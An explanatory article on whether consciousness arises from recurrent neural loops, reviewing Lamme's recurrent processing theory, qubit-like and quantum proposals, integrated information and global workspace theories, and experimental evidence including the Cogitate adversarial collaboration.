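# Can consciousness arise from recursively connected neurons? Recurrent, qubit-like and quantum hypotheses and the evidence against them

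## What do these theories claim, and what terms do they use?

Several theories trace conscious experience to loops in the brain, in which neurons send signals back to the cells or regions that signalled them. Most rely on ordinary biology alone, but a minority bring in quantum theory, the physics of atoms and electrons. The engineer John Robert Burger (2011) proposed that a neuron whose output feeds back into itself behaves like a qubit, the unit of information in a quantum computer, even though nothing quantum happens inside it. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that real quantum processes inside neurons produce experience.

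### Neurons, spikes and loops

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. Its basic signal is the spike, a large, brief change in the voltage across the cell's outer membrane, which travels along the cell and can excite or inhibit connected neurons. Spikes look much alike, so neuroscientists usually count them. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018), it remains an open question which electrical property will do most to explain consciousness. Candidates include firing rate and synchrony between brain areas.

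When someone watches a red ball roll across a table, light from the ball excites cells in the retina at the back of the eye. Their signals pass through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1), where each neuron responds to a small patch of the scene. The review *Behavior in Oblivion* describes how signals then go from V1 to more specialised areas, including V4 for colour and MT (also known as V5) for motion. Other signals continue towards the front of the brain, where neurons plan and control movement, and the person reaches out to stop the ball.

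So far, every signal has moved one way, from the eye inwards. Neuroscientists call this fast, one-way flow feedforward processing. Victor Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema pooled 48 studies of how quickly areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, respond to a sudden image. According to *Measuring unconscious cognition*, they found that the first wave of activity reaches most cortical areas within about 150 milliseconds. That leaves each cell roughly 10 milliseconds to pass the activity on, which is about the usual gap between one spike and the next. A cell that must pass on the signal with its next spike has almost no time to be influenced by feedback from later areas.

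Recurrent processing begins when signals come back. V4 and MT have connections that run back to V1, so the V1 neurons that first responded to a bit of red edge now fire under the influence of cells that respond to the ball's colour and movement. Neurons within one area also excite each other sideways, and a neuron can even act on itself. The wiring is always there, but signals run back along it only after the first wave has passed. In a loop, activity can keep going round after the input stops, whereas in a one-way chain it soon dies away. Burger's proposal depends on a pulse that keeps going round a loop.

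### Experience and reports of it

Phenomenal consciousness means having an experience at all. There is something it is like to see the red of the ball, whether or not the person mentions it. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished it from access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Whether one can occur without the other is still in dispute. Lamme allows that people can have an experience they firmly deny having. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) reply in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* that neither is a kind of consciousness by itself. On their account, a state is conscious only when its content is of a sort that can be experienced and other brain systems have access to that content.

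The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe another person's experience. Experimenters therefore rely on reports, meaning any behaviour, spoken or otherwise, by which subjects indicate what they experienced. In a typical experiment, an image appears on a screen so briefly that people see it on some trials and miss it on others. They press one button for "seen" and another for "not seen", and the experimenter compares brain activity between the two sets of trials. But pressing the right button takes attention, memory and a decision, so the activity that accompanies "seen" may come from reporting the image rather than from seeing it.

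Some researchers have tried to find out what subjects see without having them press a button. In a 2020 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hesse and Tsao showed a photograph of a person to one eye and a photograph of tacos to the other, which makes people see the two pictures alternately rather than blended. Each picture carried a small dot at a different height, and the subjects, humans and monkeys, had only to keep looking at the dot, so their gaze showed which picture they were seeing. The activity of neurons in a high-level visual area of the monkeys' brains tracked the picture the animal was experiencing. Hesse and Tsao still used human subjects' spoken or manual reports to check that gaze tracked experience. A no-report method has to be validated against reports at some point, and this limits what any experiment can establish about the theories below.

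### Coins and qubits

A bit is a system with two possible states, 0 and 1. Someone who has not looked at a bit can still describe it with probabilities. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (Watrous, 2025) gives the example of a fair coin that somebody has flipped and covered, where heads and tails each have a probability of 1/2. These probabilities describe what an onlooker knows. The coin already lies one way up, and uncovering it changes only the onlooker's knowledge.

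A qubit is a two-state system that obeys quantum theory. Two numbers describe it, an amplitude α for the state 0 and an amplitude β for the state 1, and they satisfy

|α|² + |β|² = 1.

Reading the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², so |α|² and |β|² must add up to 1. An amplitude can be negative or, more generally, complex (a number with a real and an imaginary part). It can be pictured as an arrow whose squared length is the probability and whose direction is the phase. For example, if α = (1 + 2i)/3 and β = −2/3, reading the qubit gives 0 with probability 5/9 and 1 with probability 4/9. When neither amplitude is zero, the qubit is in a superposition of 0 and 1.

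This may look like a laborious way to write down a biased coin, and if one only ever read qubits directly it would be. The difference appears when something happens to the qubit before anyone reads it. Consider the "plus" state, with amplitudes (1, 1)/√2, and the "minus" state, with amplitudes (1, −1)/√2. Read directly, each gives 0 half the time and 1 half the time, since 1/√2 and −1/√2 have the same square. Now apply a standard step, the Hadamard operation, which replaces the amplitudes (α, β) with

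((α + β)/√2, (α − β)/√2).

For the plus state, the sum is 1 and the difference is 0, so measuring the qubit now always gives 0. For the minus state, the sum is 0 and the difference is 1, so measuring it always gives 1. The minus sign, which had no effect on a direct measurement, now determines the result. This effect is called interference, in which amplitudes with the same sign add up and amplitudes with opposite signs cancel.

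A coin's probabilities can't cancel, because they are never negative. We can treat the covered coin as a qubit that is definitely 0 or definitely 1, though nobody knows which. The same operation turns a definite 0 into the plus state and a definite 1 into the minus state, and measuring either state is equally likely to give 0 or 1.

| State | Chance of 0, read directly | Chance of 0, read after the Hadamard operation |
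|---|---|---|
| Plus, (1, 1)/√2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Minus, (1, −1)/√2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Covered coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Phase can also take any value in between. If the qubit starts in the plus state and the arrow for β turns through an angle θ while the arrow for α stays fixed, the chance of reading 0 after the Hadamard operation is (1 + cos θ)/2. This falls smoothly from 1 when the arrows line up to 0 when they point in opposite directions. Turning both arrows by the same angle doesn't change the probability of any result, because only the angle between them matters.

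Two qubits are entangled when separate descriptions of each one can't fully describe the pair. For example, a pair can have amplitude 1/√2 for "both 0", 1/√2 for "both 1", and zero for the two mixed results. If the qubits had their own amplitudes, (a, b) and (c, d), the pair's amplitudes would be the products ac, ad, bc and bd. The mixed result ad can be zero only if a or d is zero, but then ac or bd would also be zero, and both must be 1/√2. Agreement alone doesn't prove entanglement, since two coins glued side by side with the same face up also always agree. But if the Hadamard operation is applied to both members of each pair, the entangled qubits still agree every time, while the coins agree only half the time.

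Entanglement also explains why superpositions are fragile. A qubit that interacts with its surroundings becomes entangled with them, and the superposition can then no longer be observed in the qubit alone, an effect called decoherence. *Quantum Decoherence (2019)* describes it as irreversible for practical purposes, because the surroundings have too many parts for anyone to control. The effect on the qubit is the same as if θ varied at random from one run to the next. The average of cos θ is then zero, so the chance of reading 0 after the Hadamard operation is 1/2, and the qubit behaves like the covered coin.

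Decoherence is the main reason most scientists treat the brain as a classical system, one that physics can describe without superpositions. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that superpositions in the brain would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. *From cacophony to hierarchy (2026)* gives a range of 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds for neural events. By these figures, even the shortest neural event lasts ten billion times as long as the longest superposition. Hameroff and others dispute Tegmark's calculation.

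Collapse is the change from a superposition to one definite outcome. If a qubit in the plus state reads 0, it stays in state 0, and a second reading gives 0 again. Physicists disagree about what collapse is. Many regard it as a rule for predicting the result of the next measurement, while Penrose holds that it is a physical event caused by the structure of space and time, whether or not anyone makes a measurement.

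### Three families of theory

The theories fall into three families, recurrent, qubit-like and quantum, and researchers have tested some far more than others. In *Consciousness in the Brain*, Perera Molligoda Arachchige, Svet and Svet (2026) say the leading recurrent theories make testable predictions and have a large body of brain-imaging work behind them, while they class quantum proposals as preliminary.

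*A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* sets out the simplest recurrent theory, in which a system is phenomenally conscious if it feeds information from later stages of processing back to earlier ones, and unconscious if it does not. Its main proponent, Lamme, has in mind loops within the sensory areas. Stanislas Dehaene also requires recurrent activity, but across a brain-wide network that makes information available to memory, speech and action. Giulio Tononi identifies consciousness with integrated information (Φ), a measure of how far a system's causal effects on itself exceed those of its parts. The most direct tests of Lamme's claim cut off the feedback but spare the first forward wave of activity. Experimenters can show a second image some 40 milliseconds after the first, which keeps the first out of awareness, or disturb the visual cortex with a magnetic pulse once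 the first wave has passed. Loops would not be necessary if people still saw the image without feedback, and they would not be sufficient if feedback continued in people who saw nothing, although a subject who denies seeing anything might still have had the experience.

Qubit-like hypotheses add that loops make neurons behave like qubits while remaining entirely classical. Burger, the main proponent, calls such neurons "simulated" qubits. He writes that they can "store simultaneous true and false" and that they are less potent than real qubits but outdo ordinary deterministic circuits. A related line of research applies the mathematics of quantum theory to whole networks of synchronised neurons. The relevant evidence is partly biological (whether living neurons keep pulses circulating as Burger requires) and partly mathematical. A neuron that fires half the time fits every row of the table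 above, including the coin's. To differ from a coin, it would need some feature that acts as a phase, so that two neurons with the same firing rate could give opposite results after an operation like the Hadamard. Even if neurons had such a feature, there would still be the question of why arithmetic of this kind should be accompanied by experience.

Quantum theories hold that real quantum processes in or around neurons produce experience or contribute to mental life. The best known is Penrose and Hameroff's orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), in which moments of experience come from collapses of quantum superpositions in microtubules, hollow protein tubes inside cells. The neuroscientist Christof Koch and collaborators at Google have proposed the reverse, that experience arises when a superposition forms. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*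 (Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues, 2025) discusses two others. Johnjoe McFadden locates consciousness in the electromagnetic field that neurons generate, and Matthew Fisher suggests that entangled atomic nuclei in clusters of calcium phosphate help coordinate neurons.

Supporters of any of these theories need evidence that the quantum states last long enough in living tissue and that disturbing them alters consciousness. One result of the second kind came in 2018, when researchers in China gave mice four isotopes of the anaesthetic gas xenon and found that their anaesthetic effects differed. The isotopes are chemically identical but differ in nuclear spin, a quantum property. In 2024 the Allen Institute in Seattle reported that Koch's group had set out to repeat the finding in flies and lab-grown human brain cells, though Koch doubted that a warm, wet brain could sustain such effects. Scientific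 American's *Experiments Prepare to Test Whether Consciousness Arises from Quantum Weirdness* describes the same plan, with fruit flies and organoids, which are lentil-sized clusters of thousands of neurons.

The distinction between the coin and the qubit also matters for microtubules. Some physicists have calculated the probability of finding a packet of energy at each of many sites along a microtubule and interpreted the spread as a sign of superposition. Gassab and colleagues object that the probabilities can be the same if the packet is at one site but nobody knows which. They recommend measures of coherence, which are zero for such a mixture and positive for a superposition.

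## Does conscious perception depend on signals that loop back?

Lamme's claim that loops within the sensory areas produce experience is called recurrent processing theory. Since the late 1990s, Lamme, of the University of Amsterdam, and other researchers have tested it with electrodes, magnetic pulses and drugs. Their results can support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that loops accompany seeing, running when a subject reports an image and failing when the subject misses it. A stronger claim is that loops cause perception, so breaking a loop should make the image disappear. Lamme goes further and holds that the looping activity is the experience, whether or not the subject reports anything.

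### Lamme's four stages

During the forward sweep of signals, neurons pick out edges, shapes and colours, and some respond specifically to faces, as the philosopher Benjamin Kozuch recounts in *A new low*. Lamme thinks all of this happens unconsciously. On his account, the sweep doesn't combine these features into objects. When we see a tangerine, for example, some neurons respond to orange and others to a round outline, but we see the colour and shape as belonging to one object. For that, neurons have to adjust their firing to what other neurons have detected, which feedback and sideways signals allow them to do.

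Lamme divides vision into four stages. The table follows Closer to Truth's *Lamme's Recurrent Processing Theory* and compares his conclusion about each stage with that of Dehaene's brain-wide network theory, usually called global workspace theory.

| Stage | Path of the signals | Conscious, for Lamme | Conscious, for Dehaene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One way, within the visual system | No | No |
| 2 | One way, onward to areas that can influence action | No | No |
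| 3 | Back and forth, locally | Yes | No |
| 4 | Back and forth, across much of the brain | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a picture sets up loops in someone's visual areas but never reaches the wider network. Dehaene would say that the person didn't see it, whereas Lamme would say that the person saw it but can't report it. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) includes a table in which proponents of five theories state their commitments. Lamme's camp states that recurrent processing is sufficient for experience, independently of attention, access, cognition or response. The table lists the theory's main challenge as its departure from introspection and report as the "gold standard" of evidence. It also classes the theory as functionalist, meaning that what matters is the function of organising and integrating features, which loops happen to perform in most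 brains.

Block adds that active loops suffice only under certain background conditions, which probably include intact connections to structures beneath the cortex. Without this requirement, the theory would be too easy to refute, since a slice of visual cortex in a dish may contain active loops and few people think that it sees.

### Seen and missed images in monkeys

The best evidence that looping signals accompany seeing comes from electrode recordings in monkeys' primary visual cortex (V1). Lamme and his colleagues showed the animals a field of short slanted lines containing a square patch of lines slanted the other way. To a human viewer, the square stands out. Each V1 neuron responds only to a small window of the screen, much smaller than the square, so the experimenters could keep the lines in that window identical while varying whether they belonged to the square or the background.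 The neuron at first responds the same way in both cases, but a little later it fires more strongly if the lines belong to the square. Because the lines in the window are identical, the difference must come from other neurons.

*Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* reports that the neurons respond to the slant of the lines about 40 milliseconds after the display appears, to the edges of the square about 40 milliseconds later, and to the square as a figure about 40 milliseconds after that. When experimenters removed the visual areas beyond V1, the responses to slant and edges remained but the response to the figure disappeared, which suggests that it depends on feedback from those areas.

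*Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia* (1998), also from Lamme's group, reports that neurons under anaesthesia kept their tuning to the features inside the window but lost the figure signal. Anaesthetics have many effects besides removing consciousness, so a comparison with a milder drug is useful. *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches* reports weak figure signals in the later visual area V4 of monkeys given fentanyl, which relieves pain without causing loss of consciousness. That fits Lamme's view, but the study differed from his in brain area as well as drug, and the researchers acknowledge that either difference could explain the contrast with his result.

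Monkeys sometimes miss even an obvious figure, which allowed another experiment to study perception without drugs. In *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* (2001), Lamme and his colleagues found that when a monkey missed the figure, V1 activity later than 100 milliseconds was selectively suppressed. Further tests placed this late activity between purely sensory processing and the stages that prepare a decision or movement, so it did not simply reflect preparation to respond.

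The group then used backward masking, in which a second image, the mask, appears soon after the first and hides it. *Masking interrupts figure-ground signals in V1* (2002) reports an experiment in which awake macaques had to detect figures followed within 100 milliseconds by a patterned mask. At the intervals that made the figure invisible, the mask eliminated the figure signal but did not affect the first burst of activity, which carried the features of the scene.

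These recordings agree well with one another, but they don't show whether the late signal produces seeing. Kozuch notes that some researchers instead explain masking by lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours. Their models need no feedback from higher areas. To test whether feedback loops contribute to seeing or only accompany it, experimenters have to disrupt them.

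### Breaking the loop with magnetic pulses

In 1989 Vahe Amassian and colleagues found that a magnetic pulse from a coil held against the back of the head could stop people from seeing an image if the pulse came 80 to 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. Lamme's supporters argue that the forward sweep has already left V1 by then, so the pulse must have disrupted the returning signals. Center and colleagues disputed this in 2019, arguing that the pulses in such studies may come early enough to interfere with the forward sweep. If so, people may miss the image because it never got through properly.

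An experiment by Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh (2001) largely avoids this problem by starting the activity in the middle of the visual system. A pulse to V5, the motion area, makes people see a phosphene, here a small moving streak of light. When the experimenters suppressed V1 with a second pulse about 25 milliseconds later, the subjects saw no streak. Because the signal began in V5, the second pulse could not have stopped it on its way up from the eye, but could have stopped a signal returning from V5 to V1. This is the strongest result for the claim that loops cause perception, although it doesn't rule out that people need a working V1 for some other reason.

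Pulses can also make a hidden image visible. Tony Ro and colleagues (2003) hid a target with a mask, and the target became visible again when they stimulated early visual areas 100 to 140 milliseconds after the mask appeared. Kozuch suggests that the pulse interrupted the loop for the mask but not the one for the target. It's hard to see why a pulse that only impaired vision would make the target easier to see, so the two images seem to keep competing, whether through loops or inhibition, well after the first sweep of signals.

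Researchers can silence V1 much more precisely in mice. *Multisensory task demands temporally extend the causal requirement for visual cortex* used mice whose inhibitory neurons in V1 had been made sensitive to light, so that a laser could silence the area at a chosen moment. When the laser came on at the same time as the visual change the mouse had to detect, activity in the excitatory neurons fell to about 5 per cent of its baseline. When it came on 200 milliseconds later, the first response was intact and only the later activity disappeared. Late silencing harmed performance only in sessions when the mice were slow to react. Late V1 activity can therefore affect a perceptual decision, but not every decision requires it. Silencing V1 also blocks its output to other areas, and a mouse's choice is a report, so the experiment does not show what, if anything, the mice experienced in the fast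 sessions.

### Drugs that block NMDA receptors

Neurons in the cortex excite one another mainly by releasing glutamate, which acts on several kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors respond quickly and are thought to carry the forward signal. In NMDA receptors, a magnesium ion blocks the channel until other receptors have excited the cell, and once the channel opens, its current takes around 100 milliseconds to die away. NMDA receptors therefore can't start a response, but they can strengthen and prolong one, as feedback to an active neuron should. If recurrent signals depend on NMDA receptors, a drug that blocks these receptors should weaken the loops without affecting the forward signal.

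The monkey evidence for this comes from *Different glutamate receptors convey feedforward and recurrent processing in macaque V1* (2012), in which researchers infused small amounts of drugs directly into V1. Two NMDA blockers reduced the figure signal, even though one lowered the neurons' overall activity and the other raised it. An AMPA blocker weakened the first response but did not selectively reduce the figure signal. The monkeys still detected the figures, as expected, since the drug reached only a small patch of cortex and the figures were easy to see. The experiment therefore links NMDA receptors to the loops but doesn't show whether the loops matter to perception.

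NMDA receptors don't reliably control feedback, either. *Attention-Induced Variance and Noise Correlation Reduction in Macaque V1* reports that an NMDA blocker did not reduce the extra firing that attention produces in V1. The researchers had expected a reduction because they assumed that this firing also depends on feedback from higher areas.

Meuwese, van Loon and colleagues, including Lamme, tested this in human volunteers in *NMDA Receptor Antagonist Ketamine Impairs Feature Integration in Visual Perception* (2013). The volunteers received the NMDA blocker ketamine in one session and salt water in another, two weeks apart. The ketamine dose was too low to anaesthetise them, and neither they nor the experimenters who tested them knew which substance they had received. On each trial the volunteers identified a letter at the centre of the screen, then judged whether three slanted lines in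 a field of horizontal ones formed a row or a column. A mask followed at intervals that shrank from 467 to 66 milliseconds.

In the 16 people analysed, ketamine made the line task harder, as predicted. It also impaired the letter task, but significantly less (p = 0.01). The volunteers felt more sedated on ketamine. Their sedation did not correlate with how much worse they did on the line task, though with 16 people a modest correlation could easily go undetected. The impairment was as large with a long interval before the mask as with a short one. On balance, the experiment gives some support to the idea that blocking NMDA receptors makes it harder to combine features, but it measured accuracy, not what the volunteers saw.

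The most careful human test, *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing* (Noorman, Stein and colleagues, 2025), used memantine, a milder NMDA blocker with fewer side effects. The stimulus contained a Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which three black discs with wedges cut out make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. The researchers trained a computer program to detect the illusion from electrical activity recorded at the scalp (EEG), and treated its success as a marker of feedback. They also used it to detect whether separate line segments were aligned, as a marker of sideways signals, and where the contrast lay, as a marker of the forward sweep. Its accuracy peaked at 86 milliseconds for contrast, 242 for alignment and 273 for the illusion.

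In the first experiment, 29 men took 20 milligrams of memantine in one session and a placebo in another. They looked for triangles in two targets hidden in a rapid stream of images. The second target was sometimes masked, and sometimes it came only 200 or 300 milliseconds after the first. That short gap produces the attentional blink, a brief lapse in which people often miss a target. The masking results fit Lamme's theory. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, masking lowered the program's score by only 0.012 for contrast but by 0.123 for the illusion, which the program could no longer detect.

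Memantine made the illusion easier to detect in the recordings, the opposite of what Noorman and colleagues had predicted. The evidence was strong for the first target, with the data about 100 times more likely if memantine had an effect than if it had none. A second experiment with 27 new volunteers repeated the finding. Memantine did not change how well people saw the triangle in either experiment.

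The team suggests several explanations. Memantine also acts on other receptors, and it may block a different population of NMDA receptors than ketamine does, which could raise visual activity or make it less variable. In some conditions the volunteers were already close to perfect, so they had little room to improve. These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result.

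*The role of recurrent processing and NMDA receptor functioning* (2025), an Amsterdam doctoral thesis that covers the memantine experiments, nonetheless concludes that these and its other studies provide "robust evidence that human conscious perception depends on recurrent processing". The memantine data don't support so strong a conclusion, because they show that memantine, an NMDA blocker, alters a brain signal associated with feedback and that people's perception can stay the same when it does.

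### Seeing without loops, and loops without seeing

In *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010), Naotsugu Tsuchiya and a colleague replied to Lamme that recurrent processing may be neither. They argued that someone may consciously perceive the gist of a scene through feedforward processing alone, in which case loops would not be necessary. Lamme agrees that the forward sweep extracts the gist of a scene, along with faces and objects, but he regards the result as unconscious. To refute him, an experimenter would have to show that someone experiences the gist while no signals return. Showing a picture briefly doesn't rule out returning signals, because loops can form after the picture has gone.

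Damage to V1 presents a harder problem for Lamme's theory. Many people who lose V1 become blind in the affected part of the visual field, yet some can still guess correctly what is there, a condition known as blindsight. The theory explains this, since information can reach V5 by another route but can't loop through V1. However, some of these patients do have experiences in the blind area. People with Riddoch syndrome see fast movement there, without shape or colour. A patient known as GY saw nothing in his blind field when experimenters stimulated V5 on the damaged side only, but he saw a moving light when they stimulated V5 on both sides. Kozuch concludes that loops are still necessary and that V1 usually is too, but that other areas, including V5 in the opposite hemisphere, can take V1's place in the loop.

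The proposal does at least predict that an extra pulse to V5 in the other hemisphere would bring back the lost streak of light in Pascual-Leone and Walsh's experiment.

Tsuchiya and his colleague also pointed to recordings that show recurrent processing in visual cortex for objects that the subject does not consciously see. If that is right, loops are not sufficient for conscious perception. Kozuch replies to evidence of this kind, drawing mostly on brain-imaging studies, that unseen images produce much less activity in the visual areas. Masked words that people did not see produced 19 per cent of the normal activity in visual areas beyond V1, and 9 per cent in the fusiform cortex, which is further along. When each eye received a different pattern, the unseen one produced about 10 per cent of the activity of the seen one. Kozuch thinks the loops probably never formed. But these scans measure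 blood flow, which reflects forward and returning signals together, and a tenth of the normal activity could still include some weak loops. Kozuch claims only that the imaging evidence is compatible with Lamme's theory, and the figures support that.

In flash suppression, a picture shown to one eye disappears from view when a different picture flashes in front of the other eye. *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex* (Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues, 2014) reports that the responses of some neurons in macaque V1 changed slightly with this suppression, whether the monkeys were awake or anaesthetised. *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* reports strong suppression in 127 cells from five anaesthetised mice. A signal once linked to conscious perception can therefore occur in an animal that presumably perceives nothing. A defender of Lamme can answer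 that the anaesthetic removed Block's background conditions, or that the suppression comes from simple inhibition and involves no loop of the right kind. The first answer is fair, but it places part of the explanation of consciousness outside the loops.

Kozuch has to change the theory most to answer an objection about images that the brain merges. Frank Scharnowski and colleagues (2009) showed five people two tiny figures, one after the other, for 30 milliseconds each. Each figure was a pair of upright bars, with the lower bar shifted slightly to one side in the first figure and to the other side in the second. People saw a single, almost straight figure. A magnetic pulse 45 to 95 milliseconds after the start made the second figure dominate what they saw, while a later pulse, up to 370 milliseconds, favoured the first. In a related experiment with moving lines, a second shift could cancel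 the first up to 450 milliseconds later. Matthias Michel and Adrien Doerig argue that the brain must have held each figure separately all that time, long enough for loops to form, even though nobody saw either one alone.

Kozuch replies that the two figures were competing, so neither settled into a proper representation. He restates the theory to say that a simple visual feature is conscious if and only if recurrent loops represent it in a stable and actionable way. A stable representation can survive disturbance, and other parts of the cognitive system can use an actionable one as a sign of something in the environment. The change makes sense, since few would expect a half-formed representation to be conscious. It also moves the theory closer to its rivals, because Lamme's distinctive claim was that experience doesn't depend on access, and Kozuch now requires at least that the rest of the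 mind could use the information.

### Are the loops the experience?

The monkey recordings are good evidence that late, feedback-dependent activity in V1 accompanies report. The paired pulses to V5 and V1 are reasonable evidence that signals returning to V1 help cause perception. Neither result shows that the loops are the experience. A global workspace theorist can accept both, because an image may have to build up in the visual areas before a wider network can take it up. Kozuch notes that some versions of workspace theory also treat recurrent processing in the visual areas as necessary.

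To separate the theories, researchers would want to find local loops in someone who reports nothing, and the attentional blink comes close to this. Noorman and colleagues found that people missed the triangle far more often during the blink, yet the program could still detect it in their brain activity well above chance. Some of that signal presumably came from trials on which people did notice the triangle. Even if the rest came from triangles they missed, the recordings and button presses would fit both theories. Lamme can say that people experienced those triangles but lost them before they could report them, while Dehaene can say that their brains assembled the triangles unconsciously.

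Lamme responds that researchers should put neural and behavioural measures "on an equal footing". If loops accompany seeing whenever we can trust the report, then in doubtful cases a loop should count for as much as the subject's denial of seeing. But researchers first had to check loops against reports, as with Hesse and Tsao's gaze method, and those reports also match activity in the wider network that Dehaene describes.

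## How have loop-based theories fared when tested against rivals?

Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) and Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory, like Lamme's theory, hold that consciousness requires loops, but they differ on which loops matter. Supporters of IIT focus mainly on the back of the cortex, while supporters of the workspace theory emphasise a network that includes the front. In 2025 a large consortium published a direct test of the two theories, and the results contradicted at least one prediction that each theory's supporters had agreed to.

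### Integrated information

Most theories of consciousness start with the brain and look for activity that accompanies experience, whereas Tononi's theory starts with experience. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out its current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They start from the fact that experience exists and list five properties that they think every experience has: it exists for the person who has it, is specific, forms a single whole, has definite borders, and has an internal structure. For each property, they state a matching requirement that a physical system must meet to be conscious.

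The need for loops follows from the requirement of wholeness. Someone who wakes up in a white bedroom doesn't experience the left side of the room separately from the right, so Albantakis and colleagues infer that the physical basis of the experience must also be one system. To test a system, they divide it into parts, replace the signals between the parts with random noise, and calculate how much less the system's present state then constrains its next and previous states. If some cut makes no difference, the system is not a single whole. A cut may block signals in only one direction, because a part that can't affect the rest, or be affected by it, doesn't belong to the system.

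For the next state, the loss is

φ = p × log₂(p / p_cut),

where p is the probability that the present state leads to a particular next state, the one it most strongly favours, and p_cut is the probability of that same state after the cut. A similar formula gives the loss for the previous state, and the smaller of the two losses counts.

Suppose two units, A and B, can each be on or off, and both are on now. In a chain, B copies A's last state, while A receives nothing from B and comes on at random half the time. In a loop, each unit copies the other.

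In the loop, both units will certainly be on at the next step, so p = 1. If noise replaces the signal from A to B, B comes on only half the time, so p_cut is 1/2 and the loss is log₂ 2 = 1. Blocking the signal from B to A gives the same loss, and blocking both gives a loss of 2. In the chain, B will certainly come on but A will only half the time, so p = 1/2. Blocking the signal from A to B lowers this to 1/4, so the loss is ½ × log₂ 2 = 1/2. Blocking signals from B to A changes nothing, because there aren't any, so the loss is 0. The calculation for the previous state gives the same numbers.

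| Signals blocked | Loss in the chain | Loss in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| From A to B | 1/2 | 1 |
| From B to A | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1/2 | 2 |

The system's integrated information, φs, is the loss from the cut that does the least damage relative to the most that cut could do. In the chain, one cut does no damage, so φs = 0. In the loop, all three cuts do as much damage as they could, and under Albantakis and colleagues' rule for ties the largest loss counts, so φs = 2.

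The same reasoning covers any purely feedforward network, however large. The units at the end of the network send nothing back, so blocking signals from them to the rest changes nothing. φs can be above zero only if signals can travel from every unit to every other. If a system meets this condition and has a higher φs than any system that overlaps with it, Albantakis and colleagues add up the integrated information of its subsets and of the overlaps among them. They equate the total, Φ, with the quantity of consciousness. A feedforward network fails the first condition, so its Φ is 0, even if it responds to every input exactly as a looped network would. Critics base what they call the unfolding argument on this possibility.

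Lamme's theory requires signals to be travelling around the loop, whereas in Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness depends on how the units could affect one another. Mudrik and colleagues' summary of IIT therefore describes neurons in a state of causal "readiness", whether or not they are firing.

### The global workspace

Dehaene describes a brain full of specialised systems that work unconsciously and largely independently. Neurons with long fibres, which he calls the workspace, connect these systems. When one piece of information is selected, some workspace neurons become active and others, which stand for what the stimulus is not, fall silent. The active ones send signals back to the sensory areas, amplifying the information and maintaining it. Activity then jumps instead of rising gradually, which he calls ignition. Speech, memory and planning can now all use the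 information, and Dehaene holds that this general availability makes it conscious.

Dehaene says the workspace includes both prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and parietal cortex, further back. He considers it an error to take the theory to be about prefrontal cortex alone, as people often do. But he does claim that any conscious content should show up in prefrontal cortex as well as in the areas connected to it, which experimenters can test.

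The theories also disagree about what loops contribute. Dehaene thinks consciousness is a kind of information processing, which a machine could in principle carry out. Supporters of IIT think an experience is a structure of causes and effects in a physical system, and that no computation is itself an experience.

### The Cogitate experiment

In an adversarial collaboration, rival researchers design an experiment together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side. The Cogitate Consortium brought together Tononi, Koch and Melanie Boly for IIT, Dehaene for the workspace theory, and a larger group committed to neither, which collected and analysed the data. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace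 and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in Nature.

Of the study's 256 participants, 120 had functional MRI scans, which track blood flow, and 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the magnetic fields of active neurons. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. All viewed clearly visible faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes, which faced left, right or forward and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to respond only to a few rare targets, so the team could study pictures that people saw but had no reason to report. For the MRI and MEG data, the team used a third of the sample to settle its methods and ran the test on the rest.

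The first set of predictions concerned where the brain holds the content of an experience. The team trained computer programs to tell from brain activity whether a person was looking at a face or an object. With the implanted electrodes, the programs were right more than 95 per cent of the time using activity from the back of the cortex, for roughly as long as the picture lasted. Using prefrontal activity, they were right about 70 per cent of the time, for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Both theories allow for these results. The direction a face was pointing was a harder test for the workspace theory. The programs could read it from the back of the cortex with electrodes, MRI and MEG, but could not read it from prefrontal electrodes or MRI. With prefrontal MEG they were right 35 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 33, and even that signal may have leaked from areas further back.

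The theories differ more sharply about how the brain sustains an experience. Supporters of IIT predicted that activity at the back of the cortex would last as long as the picture was shown. Dehaene's side predicted a burst in prefrontal cortex 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appeared and another after it vanished, with little activity in between. Of 657 electrodes at the back, 25 tracked the picture's duration. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, none showed the predicted pair of bursts, although many responded when the picture appeared. Some electrodes in visual areas responded both when the picture appeared and when it vanished, so the method could detect the pattern.

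IIT passed this part of the test, but the agreed criteria were lenient, requiring lasting information about only one feature of the picture. Information about category lasted, while information about which way a face was pointing faded after about half a second, even though people presumably still saw which way it pointed.

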